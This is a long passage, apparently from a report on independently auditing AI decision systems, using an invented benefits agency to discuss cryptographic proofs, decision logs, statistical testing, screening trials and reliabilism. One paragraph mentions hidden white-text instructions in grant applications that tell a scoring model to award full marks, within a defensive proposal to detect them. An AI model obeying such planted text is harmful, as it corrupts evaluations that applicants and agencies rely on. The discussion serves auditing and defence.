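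Producing a proof for a large model can be very slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists reported performance figures for several systems, and warns that differences in hardware, security and input length prevent direct comparison. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) had processed 2,048 tokens. If the agency's model were that size and each claim that long, proving a year's 100,000 decisions would take one graphics processor two and a half years. Proving a random sample of 300 would take less than three days, but the agency would have to commit to a fixed model and log before learning which 300 the assessor had picked.

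Costs may be falling fast. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, on one processor. At that speed, a model that wrote 500 tokens about each claim could prove the whole year's output in 11 days, not counting the time needed to read the files.

Other researchers save time by proving less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a developer takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a record of a 7-billion-parameter model's calculations, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The assessor then checks selected parts of the calculation, which reveals some of the model's parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies a trained language model's performance without retracing its training. Producing the certificate took 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters,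 and checking it took less than half a second.

*ZKBoost* (2026) is closer to what a benefits agency might use. It gives the first proof of training for XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees and is suited to predicting fraud and credit risk. The current version requires the assessor to take part while the developer produces the proof, so a tribunal couldn't check it independently afterwards.

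Sealed hardware is another option. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the developer sends a model and the auditor sends a test, both encrypted, to an isolated part of a computer, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The hardware signs a statement linking the model, the test and the result. Users can later get a similar statement linking an answer to the audited model. Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, which in this case was Amazon.

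The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the isolation and $0.12 on a graphics processor. If the agency's claims averaged 2,000 tokens, a year's screening would cost about $11,600 instead of $240 on a graphics processor. The increase is small compared with the cost of wrongly stopping thousands of payments. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer graphics processors with built-in isolation to reduce the extra cost considerably.

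### What a decision log has to hold

All of these checks depend on what the agency recorded at the time. If the woman appeals eight months later, the tribunal will need enough information to reconstruct her case.

| Part of the log | Entry for the woman's claim | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The 20 facts as the system received them, and her original form | Finds a typing error |
| Version | Hashes of the formula and threshold | Identifies the software to run again |
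| Settings | For a language model, its full instructions, randomness setting and seed | Allows a fair re-run |
| Output | A score of 60 and a flag, plus any stated reasoning | Shows whether the re-run matches |
| Reviewer's action | Who opened the claim and when, which documents they read, what they decided and why | Shows whether anyone reviewed the flag |
| Outcome | Overpayment confirmed, ruled out or never established, and the result of any appeal | Shows whether the flag was right |

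"Never established" needs its own category because otherwise staff may count an unanswered letter as an overpayment. If a language model made the decision, the logged input must include everything the model was given, such as the caseworker's note about "another overpayment". The agency should also log claims that the system didn't flag, since an assessor looking for missed overpayments has to sample from those.

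Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a similar record for public bodies that use language models to help score grant applications. Before the model reads an application, a cleaning step would look for hidden instructions, such as white text telling the model to award full marks, and log anything suspicious. Sealed hardware would then sign and date the score, along with hashes of the original application, the cleaned version, the model and the scoring rules. The agency would record the panel's final decision separately. Bicakci stresses that the record shows which model and rules the agency used, and that a poor model can still produce poor evaluations that are verifiable.

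A deployer could also edit its log after a complaint. Bicakci recommends a log that accepts new entries but reveals any change to existing ones. A small agency could get much of the same protection by sending a hash of each day's log to the public audit office that evening.

The law requires less than this. From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk systems such as benefit screeners to record events automatically. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. According to the Future of Life Institute's online guide to the Act, developers must keep the logs for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. A log kept for only six months would be deleted before the woman's appeal in the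 eighth month.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs mostly record technical events and miss failures in how people and AI work together. It proposes that logs also record who had authority at each step, when someone exercised oversight, and who was responsible for the final decision. Without a record of who was responsible, the agency could blame the caseworker for the woman's lost payment while the caseworker blamed the system.

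### A full procedure and its first trials

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have combined records, interviews and testing into one procedure. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, divide it into four steps:

1. The assessor names the people in each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the communities affected.
2. The assessor interviews them about every stage from the original reason for using AI to monitoring after launch, and collects the data, code, models and documents.
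3. For each topic, the assessor grades both the process and its results as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.
4. The assessor writes a report with recommendations and one of four overall grades, the lowest of which is "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation."

Grading process and results separately is useful because the agency might have held careful meetings about false positives and still have a system that produces 4,900 of them. Or it might have good figures this year but nobody responsible for noticing when they get worse.

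The team tried the procedure on two systems. They interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which a large company had already abandoned, and seven about a tool that a public agency was testing for allocating housing assistance. The interviews revealed problems in both cases. Leaders had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the company was doing something with AI. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". A housing worker said there was no way to get concrete information about the housing tool's effects.

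Kim and colleagues collected no training data, performance figures or documentation in either trial, so they tested the interviews but hardly tested the grading of results. They also interviewed nobody seeking housing. They revised the procedure after the first trial, so that trial served more to design the procedure than to test it. Six outside experts generally found the procedure comprehensive and usable, but they judged it from a ten-minute presentation and a discussion. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such an assessment. Kim and colleagues present all this as early evidence and call for studies that follow systems over time and compare teams that use the procedure with teams that don't.

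### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Developers have reasons to resist this much access. A competitor could copy a leaked model, and criminals could misuse a powerful one. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements that carry penalties. An AI auditor could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, or run tests remotely without being able to copy the model. The auditor could also develop tests on a mock version and have the developer run them on the real one. Casper and colleagues add that developers' own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

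Brundage and colleagues concede that remote access is still hard to design, since some combinations of results could let an auditor reconstruct the model. For the most sensitive material, they suggest admitting only part of the audit team, or having an AI summarise documents that the auditors may not read. Someone would then have to check the reliability of the summarising AI as well.

Agencies also worry that people will game a system once they know how it works. Bicakci makes this argument about grant applications, and a benefits agency might fear that claimants would adjust their answers to stay below 60 points. That may justify withholding the formula from the public, but not from an assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

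Privacy is a harder objection because claimants never agreed to let an outside firm read about their health or debts. The assessor can reduce the intrusion by reading 300 files instead of 100,000, working on the agency's computers and removing names. But the assessor can't test whether the system treats people fairly across nationality and disability without knowing both, so those details have to stay in the test data, with limits on who may see them and for how long.

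EU law already requires developers to disclose some material in stages. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, developers must give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and data sets used to develop a high-risk system, so far as the authorities need them for their tasks. The authorities can get the source code only on a reasoned request, if they need it to assess whether the system complies and if checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. These powers don't extend to a buyer's assessor or a claimant.

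A tribunal hearing the woman's appeal could work in a similar order, first asking for her log entry and a re-run of her claim. If the result didn't match, an expert bound to secrecy could inspect the formula, and then the source code if the formula didn't explain the difference. If the supplier refused, the expert could report inadequate access, and the agency would have to defend the flag without relying on the software.

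## Testing the decisions against outcomes

An assessor who has the software, the log and the claim files can compare the system's decisions with what later proved true. For the invented agency, this means finding out which claims contained an overpayment and counting how often the flags were right. The counting takes an afternoon, but it is much harder to find out whether each claim was overpaid and to work out how far a result from 1,000 claims holds for the other 99,000.

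### A test on 1,000 claims

The assessor starts by drawing 1,000 claims at random from all those the system processed in the year, flagged or not. The assessor needs to check any exclusions at this stage. Even a seemingly harmless rule, such as removing claims with badly scanned payslips, may well exclude the claims the system handles worst.

Two experienced caseworkers then produce the reference answers by reviewing each claim in full, separately and without seeing the system's score. A third settles any disagreement, and claims that remain unclear go into a separate category. The assessor should finalize these answers before running the software, because people look harder for an overpayment when they know the system has flagged a claim.

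When bad cases are rare, small mistakes in the reference answers can greatly distort a system's measured sensitivity. About 20 of the 1,000 claims will contain an overpayment. If the caseworkers also mislabel 1% of the 980 sound claims as overpaid, they add about ten false overpayments to the 20 real ones. The system catches 16 of the real ones and almost none of the false ones, so its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to about 55%. Caseworkers who can see the system's flags may also agree with it when it is wrong, which makes it look better than it is.

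The assessor then runs the system on all 1,000 claims and scores the results. Suppose it catches 16 of the 20 overpayments and wrongly flags 45 of the 980 sound claims. Its sensitivity is 80% and its false positive rate is 4.6%, which appear to meet the agency's draft claim of at least 80% and at most 5%.

A different random sample of 1,000 claims would have given different counts. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 16 overpayments caught out of 20, it runs from about 56% to 94%. A system that caught 56% of all overpayments would catch 16 or more out of 20 in about one test in 40, and a system that caught 94% would catch 16 or fewer about as rarely. The result is therefore consistent with both an excellent system and one that misses nearly half of all overpayments.

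For 45 wrong flags out of 980, the interval is about 3.4% to 6.1%. The 5% limit lies inside it, so the test has not established whether the system meets the limit. To pass, the system needs the whole interval to be below 5%, which would have required at most 35 wrong flags out of 980. If the rate stayed at 4.6%, the system would also pass with a larger test of about 11,000 sound claims, while a system that wrongly flagged only 3% could pass with about 500. A system whose true rate is exactly 5%, like the one in the error table, would pass only about one test in 40 however many claims the assessor used, so a developer who promises 5% needs a system whose true rate is comfortably lower.

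These intervals cover only the luck of the draw. They make no allowance for wrong reference answers, or for next year's claimants being different.

### Adding more of the rare cases

Reviewers of a random sample spend nearly all their effort on sound claims. If the agency has kept the results of random full reviews from earlier years, the assessor can build a test of the same size from 200 overpaid claims and 800 sound ones. If the system catches 160 of the 200 overpaid claims, the rate is the same 80%, but the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. If it wrongly flags 37 of the 800 sound claims, the interval for the false positive rate barely widens, to between 3.3% and 6.3%.

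Precision calculated directly from such a sample would be 81%, because overpayments are ten times as common in it as in the caseload. Precision is about 26% when the earlier formula is applied to the measured sensitivity and false positive rate with the real share of 2%. The test would also overstate sensitivity if an older version of the software had flagged the 200 overpaid claims, because they would be the kind of overpayment such software finds easily.

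Small groups of claimants also need extra sampling. A group that makes up 1% of the caseload supplies about ten claims to a random sample of 1,000, too few to show whether the system treats that group worse. The assessor can draw several hundred more claims from that group and report them separately. An assessor who compares 20 groups this way should expect about one to look unusual by chance, so a surprising result is worth testing again on fresh claims.

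### Tests in which nothing goes wrong

Some errors should almost never happen. Suppose the agency's rules exempt terminally ill claimants from checks, and the assessor wants to know whether the system ever flags them. A system that fails in 1% of such cases gets through *n* cases without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches 299. So 299 clean cases justify saying, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is under 1%. In general, if *C* is the confidence wanted and *R* is the share of cases that must be free of failure, the number of clean cases needed is

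*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is under 1% takes 299 test cases with no failures, or 473 if there is one failure. Showing that the rate is under 0.1% takes 2,995 cases with no failures. The number of failure-free cases needed is roughly three divided by the rate. The cases also have to vary as real ones do, because 299 near-copies of one case provide little more evidence than a single case.

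The test is weaker evidence if a developer can repeat it and report only the best result. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 tests on fresh samples. The developer or assessor should therefore announce each test before running it and report every result.

### Miles without a death

The lower the acceptable failure rate, the more testing it takes to show that a system meets it. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the formula above to calculate that self-driving cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. That would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common, the same calculation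 gives just under 4 million miles.

Measuring the death rate is harder than showing that it lies below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, an assessor would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate the cars' safety by test driving alone before selling them. They also pointed out that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars improve.

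The self-driving taxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is just short of the 275 million needed to show a lower death rate than human drivers have, a figure that assumes no deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence, because average drivers would have about a 5% chance of matching it. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical result on deaths and does not report them separately.

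The evidence on injuries is much stronger. By Waymo's count, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three where 58 were expected. If we treat the 58 as exact, the interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. For crashes causing any injury, the reduction was 82%.

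The human drivers in this comparison include drunk and tired ones, so these figures show whether the cars are safer than present traffic, not whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person. The comparison also leaves out motorways. When Waymo cannot get a police report in time, it records a crash's severity as unknown. Only about three crashes are recorded as serious, so if three more turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to about 90%. Waymo also pools results from every version of its software, which makes the total weaker evidence about a recent release. It relies on separate safety tests and a written safety case before each release.

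*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports broadly similar results from an independent study. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than with human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to decide which crashes to compare, because until a rule change in 2025 companies had to report even scrapes that most drivers would never mention. Of 736 crashes on public roads in which any company's automation was engaged, they counted only 22%.

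Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. Waymo's later figures for the same city, covering 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two results cover different periods and kinds of crash, and quoting only the 4% figure in 2026 would be about as misleading as a company quoting only its best city. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because the other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can say how often their cars crash.

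### Accurate about the wrong outcome

A larger sample does not correct a badly chosen outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the same score, Black patients had more chronic illnesses. The health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, so their lower costs made them look healthier than they were.

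Obermeyer and colleagues tested the software's predictions against both costs and the number of chronic illnesses, the second of which was closer to the programme's purpose. Choosing patients by illness would have raised the Black share of those the software enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A test against costs alone would have missed this entirely, and adding a million patients would only have narrowed the confidence interval around a reassuring figure.

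The invented agency could make a similar mistake by counting a flag as correct when it leads to recovered money. Two claimants may have received the same overpayment, but the agency can deduct it from one claimant's wages and may never get it back from the other. Software trained and tested on recovered money would learn to flag the first kind of claimant more often. The assessor can score the 1,000 decisions against both the full review's finding and the money recovered. If the two error rates differ sharply, the agency has to decide which outcome the software should predict.

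### Outcomes that nobody sees

The agency normally reviews only the claims that the system flags, so its records would contain the 1,600 overpayments found this way and perhaps 30 found through tip-offs. Someone could truthfully report that the system had caught 98% of known overpayments, even though it had missed 400 and its real sensitivity was 80%.

Breast screening shows the size of the effect, because cancers missed at screening often surface later. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes a test on 13,896 past examinations, 1,254 of them from women with cancer. That is about 9%, compared with under 1% in ordinary screening, because the researchers oversampled cancer cases as described above. The AI gave its highest score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, but to only 40.0% of those that appeared between screenings, some of which may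 not have been visible on the images. The figure for all known cancers was 79.9%, but a tester who knew only about the cancers that radiologists had caught would have reported 92.7%.

The agency can fill the gap by reviewing a random sample of unflagged claims. If 1,000 reviews turn up four overpayments, the year's total of missed overpayments is probably between about 100 and 950, which puts sensitivity between 63% and 94%. With 5,000 reviews and 21 overpayments, the range for sensitivity would be 73% to 87%. Managers will be tempted to cut these reviews because they find little money. Without them, the developer would retrain the system only on the kinds of claim it already flags, and the system would keep missing any kind of overpayment it had missed before.

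Records don't always show whether a decision was right. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. To find out, it could lend to a small random sample of the applicants its system would reject and accept any losses as the cost of the test. A decision can also change the outcome. If a warning leads a nurse to treat a patient in time to prevent sepsis, the record makes the warning look false. Distinguishing such cases from false alarms requires comparing similar patients with and without the warning.

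### How much the reporting can change

Someone reporting a test has a good deal of freedom even when the sample and reference answers are fixed. Yorke's experiment with questions to British prime ministers, described earlier, illustrates this. Eight set-ups of one language model were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant differences in accuracy, but they labelled about a quarter of the questions differently. The counts below cover the 1,199 questions that all eight set-ups labelled.

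| How the eight labels compare with the human coders' label | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All eight match it | 717 | 59.8% |
| Some match it | 215 | 17.9% |
| None match it, and all eight agree with one another | 191 | 15.9% |
| None match it, and the eight disagree | 76 | 6.3% |

The 191 shared disagreements show why it is risky to trust a model's answers because they are unanimous across several runs. All eight set-ups used the same model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. A different model, or a person who hasn't seen the labels, would provide a better check.

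Yorke then kept only the 908 questions on which all eight set-ups agreed. The accuracy of the standard set-up rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed. The counts imply that it was right on only about 41% of the 291 excluded questions. The exclusions also removed half of the questions on public lands, so the higher figure covered a different mix of topics. An agency could fairly quote 79.0% for the cases it leaves to the machine if people decided all the disputed ones, but it would also have to say that the disputed cases were a quarter of the total.

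A rule for sending doubtful cases to people can be just as unreliable. Yorke considered a rule that would send a question to a reviewer whenever the model gave its topic code a probability below 0.99. Under the standard set-up, the rule would have sent 36.0% of questions to review. The model was right on only about 45% of those, compared with 83.6% of the rest, so the rule did pick out weaker answers. But when the model was told to reason step by step, the same rule would have sent only 0.9% to review, about 11 questions in 1,200, and accuracy on the rest was almost the same as accuracy overall. Across all eight set-ups, the share sent to review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

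The probability came from a fixed position in the text, which may fall before the answer when reasoning comes first, so this result does not show that reasoning makes a model overconfident. No real reviewers took part, either. Still, an agency using either set-up could promise that "a person checks every uncertain case", and that promise would mean something very different under each.

Whether the changing labels matter depends on how they are used. The same five topics were the most common under every set-up, which is good enough for a broad picture of what Parliament discusses. But under three of the set-ups, international affairs overtook government operations as the largest topic, which never happened when Yorke repeated one set-up five times. Stable totals don't help a claimant whose payment depends on a single label, because that label can still change.

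The experiment's accuracy figures do not describe an ordinary week's questions, because Yorke drew 60 questions from most topics even though government operations alone makes up 17.4% of the archive. The original experiment had 17 set-ups, but the raw outputs were lost when a cloud environment was deleted, and usable labels and scores survived for only eight. The five repeats took place about five months later, so changes in the model may account for some of the apparent effect of the set-ups.

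Official documents leave much of this reporting to the organisation. Yorke analysed 37 from the UK and the EU and found that they call for testing and human oversight but do not consistently call for organisations to report changed labels, shared disagreements or excluded cases. A guide by several countries' audit offices recommends running the same instructions several times but does not specify how much disagreement is too much. In an example from one British testing framework, a system passes if reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The invented system would pass easily if all its decisions counted as outputs but fail by a wide margin if only its flags did, so an outside party has to ask what counts as an "output".

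### From old cases to randomised trials

Tests also differ in how closely they resemble real use. Tests on past or simulated cases resemble it least, followed by running the system alongside current practice without acting on its decisions. Randomised trials resemble it most. The cheaper tests are still worth doing first, because a system that fails on past cases does not need a trial.

Testing an AI on past cases is faster because the outcomes are already known. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, Danish researchers ran a commercial AI on 257,671 mammograms from 2014 to 2018. They counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy had confirmed it, and as healthy if she had stayed free of cancer for 24 months. With new patients, they would have had to wait two years for that follow-up.

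Whether an AI performs well enough also depends on what it would replace. In the Danish data, a single radiologist caught 63.7% of cancers, while two radiologists, with a procedure for settling disagreements, caught 73.9%. An AI that equalled one radiologist would fall about ten percentage points short of ordinary Danish practice. A test on old images also cannot show whether radiologists would follow good advice and reject bad, because nobody acts on the AI's answers in such a test.

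Simulated cases allow some of that interaction. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, worked through cases by asking for more information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

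The sample is large enough to put the 83% between about 78% and 87%, so chance does not explain the lead. The choice of comparison matters more. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) described the previous year's version as more than four times as accurate as physicians. The 2026 version was about 2.3 times as accurate as physicians who could look things up. These doctors were generalists working alone, while specialists or teams usually handle such cases in a hospital, as the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) notes. Nobody has yet shown how a team of specialists would score.

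According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs*, the 2025 test used only complex teaching cases and included no healthy patients, so it could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people. The emergency cases bring the test closer to ordinary medicine. But simulated patients do not get better or worse, and EconoTimes points out that the scores cannot show whether treatment or health would improve. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system while physicians assess them independently.

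That plan resembles silent running, in which the system processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. For the invented agency, this is the cheapest way to find out whether the software beats its own caseworkers. Suppose the system and the caseworkers each pick 6,500 claims a year, and 1,500 appear on both lists. Claims that both pick or both pass over cannot affect which of them does better, so the assessor needs to review only claims picked by one and not the other. Each list has 5,000 of these. If the assessor reviews a random sample of 500 from each group and finds 105 overpayments among the system's picks and 60 among the caseworkers', the system would find about 450 more overpayments a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 220 to 680. The test takes 1,000 reviews, and nobody loses a payment because of the system's output.

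If an AI is tested in cancer screening and nobody follows up the cases that it alone flags, researchers may wait years to learn whether it was right, and a woman with cancer may go untreated in the meantime. A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD therefore had the AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that any examination the AI scored above a set level went to the doctors' joint review, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Since the AI and both radiologists read every woman's images, the researchers could compare different pairings on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.09.

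A randomised trial measures what happens when people use the system. The largest in breast screening is MASAI, in which researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and marked suspicious areas for them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that AI cut their reading work by 44.2%.

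Finding more cancers at screening does not prove a benefit, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. Fewer interval cancers would mean that screening was missing fewer dangerous tumours. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

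The researchers had decided beforehand that AI-supported reading would count as no worse than the standard if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. It passed narrowly, with a confidence interval running from a third fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The confidence interval is wide because there were only about 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women. Sensitivity rose clearly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

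*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an early analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The trial's researchers took this as evidence that the AI was not making detection worse, and left any stronger conclusion to the full trial.

MASAI tested one arrangement of software and staff in one country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also covers a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each examination and AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The reviewers pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and the Korean study into one figure, but advised against using it because the three studies addressed different questions. A hospital should look for the study whose arrangement most resembles its own.

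The invented agency could run a trial too. If it already stops payments as soon as the system flags a claim, it could instead give a randomly chosen half of flagged claimants a month's notice, then count how many in each group fall behind with the rent. Suppose 8% fall behind when payments stop immediately and 6% when they get notice. The trial would need about 2,550 households in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The agency flags 6,500 a year, so it could enrol enough in less than a year. It would then have to guess less about how much harm a wrong flag does.

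### Proofs that cover every input

However many claims an assessor tests, the next one may behave differently. A formal proof removes that doubt for certain properties. Someone writes the property in a mathematical language and derives it from the program's code. A simple checking program then confirms every step. The proof covers every input within its stated limits, including ones nobody has tried, whereas the zero-knowledge proof described earlier shows that a particular calculation took place.

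Such proofs have long taken too much work for most software. The one for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models can now do some of this work, and the checking program rejects any step they get wrong. But a proof covers only the stated property under the stated conditions. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size doesn't rule out crashes on larger inputs or show that the program's answers are correct.

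For the agency's points score, an assessor could try to prove that nationality never changes the total, that the software flags exactly the claims with 60 points or more, and that a later reporting date never lowers the score. If all 20 facts were yes-or-no answers, a computer could check these properties by trying all 1,048,576 combinations. Earnings and dates allow far too many possible claims to try each one, but a proof based on the formula can cover them all.

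Proofs cannot replace the sample and the reference answers, because an error rate depends on who claims and what their circumstances are. If a language model makes the decisions, even a simple property such as ignoring nationality is far harder to prove. It is easier to prove properties of the software around the model. For example, the agency could obtain a proof that no payment stops until the log contains a caseworker's approval, whatever the model writes.

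## Judging a single decision

Suppose the invented agency's system has passed every test in its contract, and the woman with two part-time jobs appeals against the flag on her claim. The agency's lawyer points to the system's record. The assessor's tests describe thousands of decisions, and the tribunal must decide how much they establish about hers.

### A good record as grounds for belief

One answer comes from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed the view, gave the example that a good cup of espresso makes another good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine than if an unreliable one made it by luck. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied the idea to computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to check. They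 argue that a person is justified in believing a reliable simulation's result without following the calculation. Durán later extended the argument to algorithms in *Beyond transparency* (2025), which contrasts it with the view that justification requires examining an algorithm's inner workings.

The reliabilist standard suits outside parties, who can often count a system's results but seldom see inside it. However, the same record can justify one belief and not another. If a caseworker believed each flagged claim contained an overpayment, she would be wrong about three times in four, so by this standard the flag does not justify her belief. She would be justified in believing an unflagged claim is sound, because 99.6% of unflagged claims are.

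In Goldman's version, a reliable process justifies a belief even if nobody can show that the process is reliable. That doesn't help a tribunal, which needs evidence of reliability. Durán and Formanek add the requirement that people who rely on a method of establishing reliability must be able to give reasons for trusting that method too. Their example is a simulation of segregation that starts from a random arrangement of people. Nobody should trust its results if the random number generator is faulty. The agency's equivalent of the random number generator would be the full reviews that supply the reference answers. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends. In an appeal, it can reasonably end when neither side has a specific reason to doubt whatever would be checked next.

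They list four sources of reliability: checks of the program against its specification and the world, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own. Durán's later version, as *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises it, also counts the social processes by which communities accept a system. Acceptance deserves little weight unless it followed good tests, since hundreds of hospitals accepted Epic's first sepsis model.

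### Which record applies to her

Durán and Formanek expect a process that is reliable in one situation to be reliable in a similar one. But the woman's claim can be grouped with other claims by many different similarities, and the system's record varies from group to group. The rows below the first one add more invented figures to the example.

| Flagged claims that resemble hers | Number | Overpaid | Share overpaid |
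|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged claims | 6,500 | 1,600 | 24.6% |
| Irregular hours | 1,620 | 320 | 19.8% |
| A score of exactly 60 | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Irregular hours, two employers and a late report | 60 | 30 | 50% |

She belongs to all four groups, and every row is accurate. The agency's lawyer would quote 50%, and her lawyer would quote 8%. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the reference class problem.

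A common suggestion is to use the narrowest group that has enough cases to give a stable rate. That favours the last row, but with only 60 claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. Matching her on all 20 facts would probably leave no other claim to compare with hers. Two equally narrow groups may also have different rates, and we can't tell from statistics alone which group is relevant. The agency can at least choose its groups before it looks at the results, and publish them. If it picks a group only after she appeals, the tribunal should ask for the rates in the groups it didn't choose.

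### Good odds and a reason about her

Suppose the odds were much better, and the agency found that 80% of claims from one employer's staff contained an overpayment and stopped paying all of them. A reliabilist could accept that a fairly reliable process produced each decision. But the agency has told these people nothing about their own pay, so the one in five whose claims are sound have no specific finding to correct.

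Robert Nozick proposed testing a belief by asking whether the person would stop holding it in similar circumstances where it was false, as Vardi and Sedoc (2026) recount in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*. The agency fails this test because it would also have stopped the money of an employee who had been paid correctly. If it had compared her payslips with her claim, a correct claim would probably have led to a different decision.

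The reliabilist can reply that reasons are often wrong, and that most claimants would prefer an accurate decision without reasons to a well-explained mistake. That is a fair point about choosing between systems, but reasons also help make decisions accurate. If one wrong flag in ten came from a typing error that the claimant would recognise, showing people the facts used would let them correct 490 flags a year. They could not do this if the reasons were too vague to check.

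Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every consequential choice should come with a condition that would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. The proposal concerns AI agents that write software, but it also suits benefits letters. A claimant can do little to challenge a letter that says "We flagged your claim because of your working pattern." If the letter says "We flagged your claim because you reported 16 hours and your payslips show 22," the claimant can challenge it with a payslip. If the agency also lets someone change the hours and run the claim again, they can check whether the mismatch affected the decision. This test can expose a made-up condition.

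Lumbroso's own cases illustrate the practice in one person's work but don't show that it leads to better decisions. The paper also cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from the same risk score in ways that varied by race. The rules did not require judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess. Researchers found the pattern in the totals, but that gave an individual defendant little to use in an appeal.

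### Recommendations with no reference answer

A full review can eventually supply a reference answer for the agency's flags, but some other decisions have none. If a caseworker asks a language model whether to telephone a flagged claimant or write to her first, later events may never show which was right. Vardi and Sedoc propose a "reliance certificate" for recommendations like this, where a model picks one of two options. The certificate records whether the model keeps the same preference through four sets of tests.

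| Test | What the tester changes | Example | Grade if the preference reverses |
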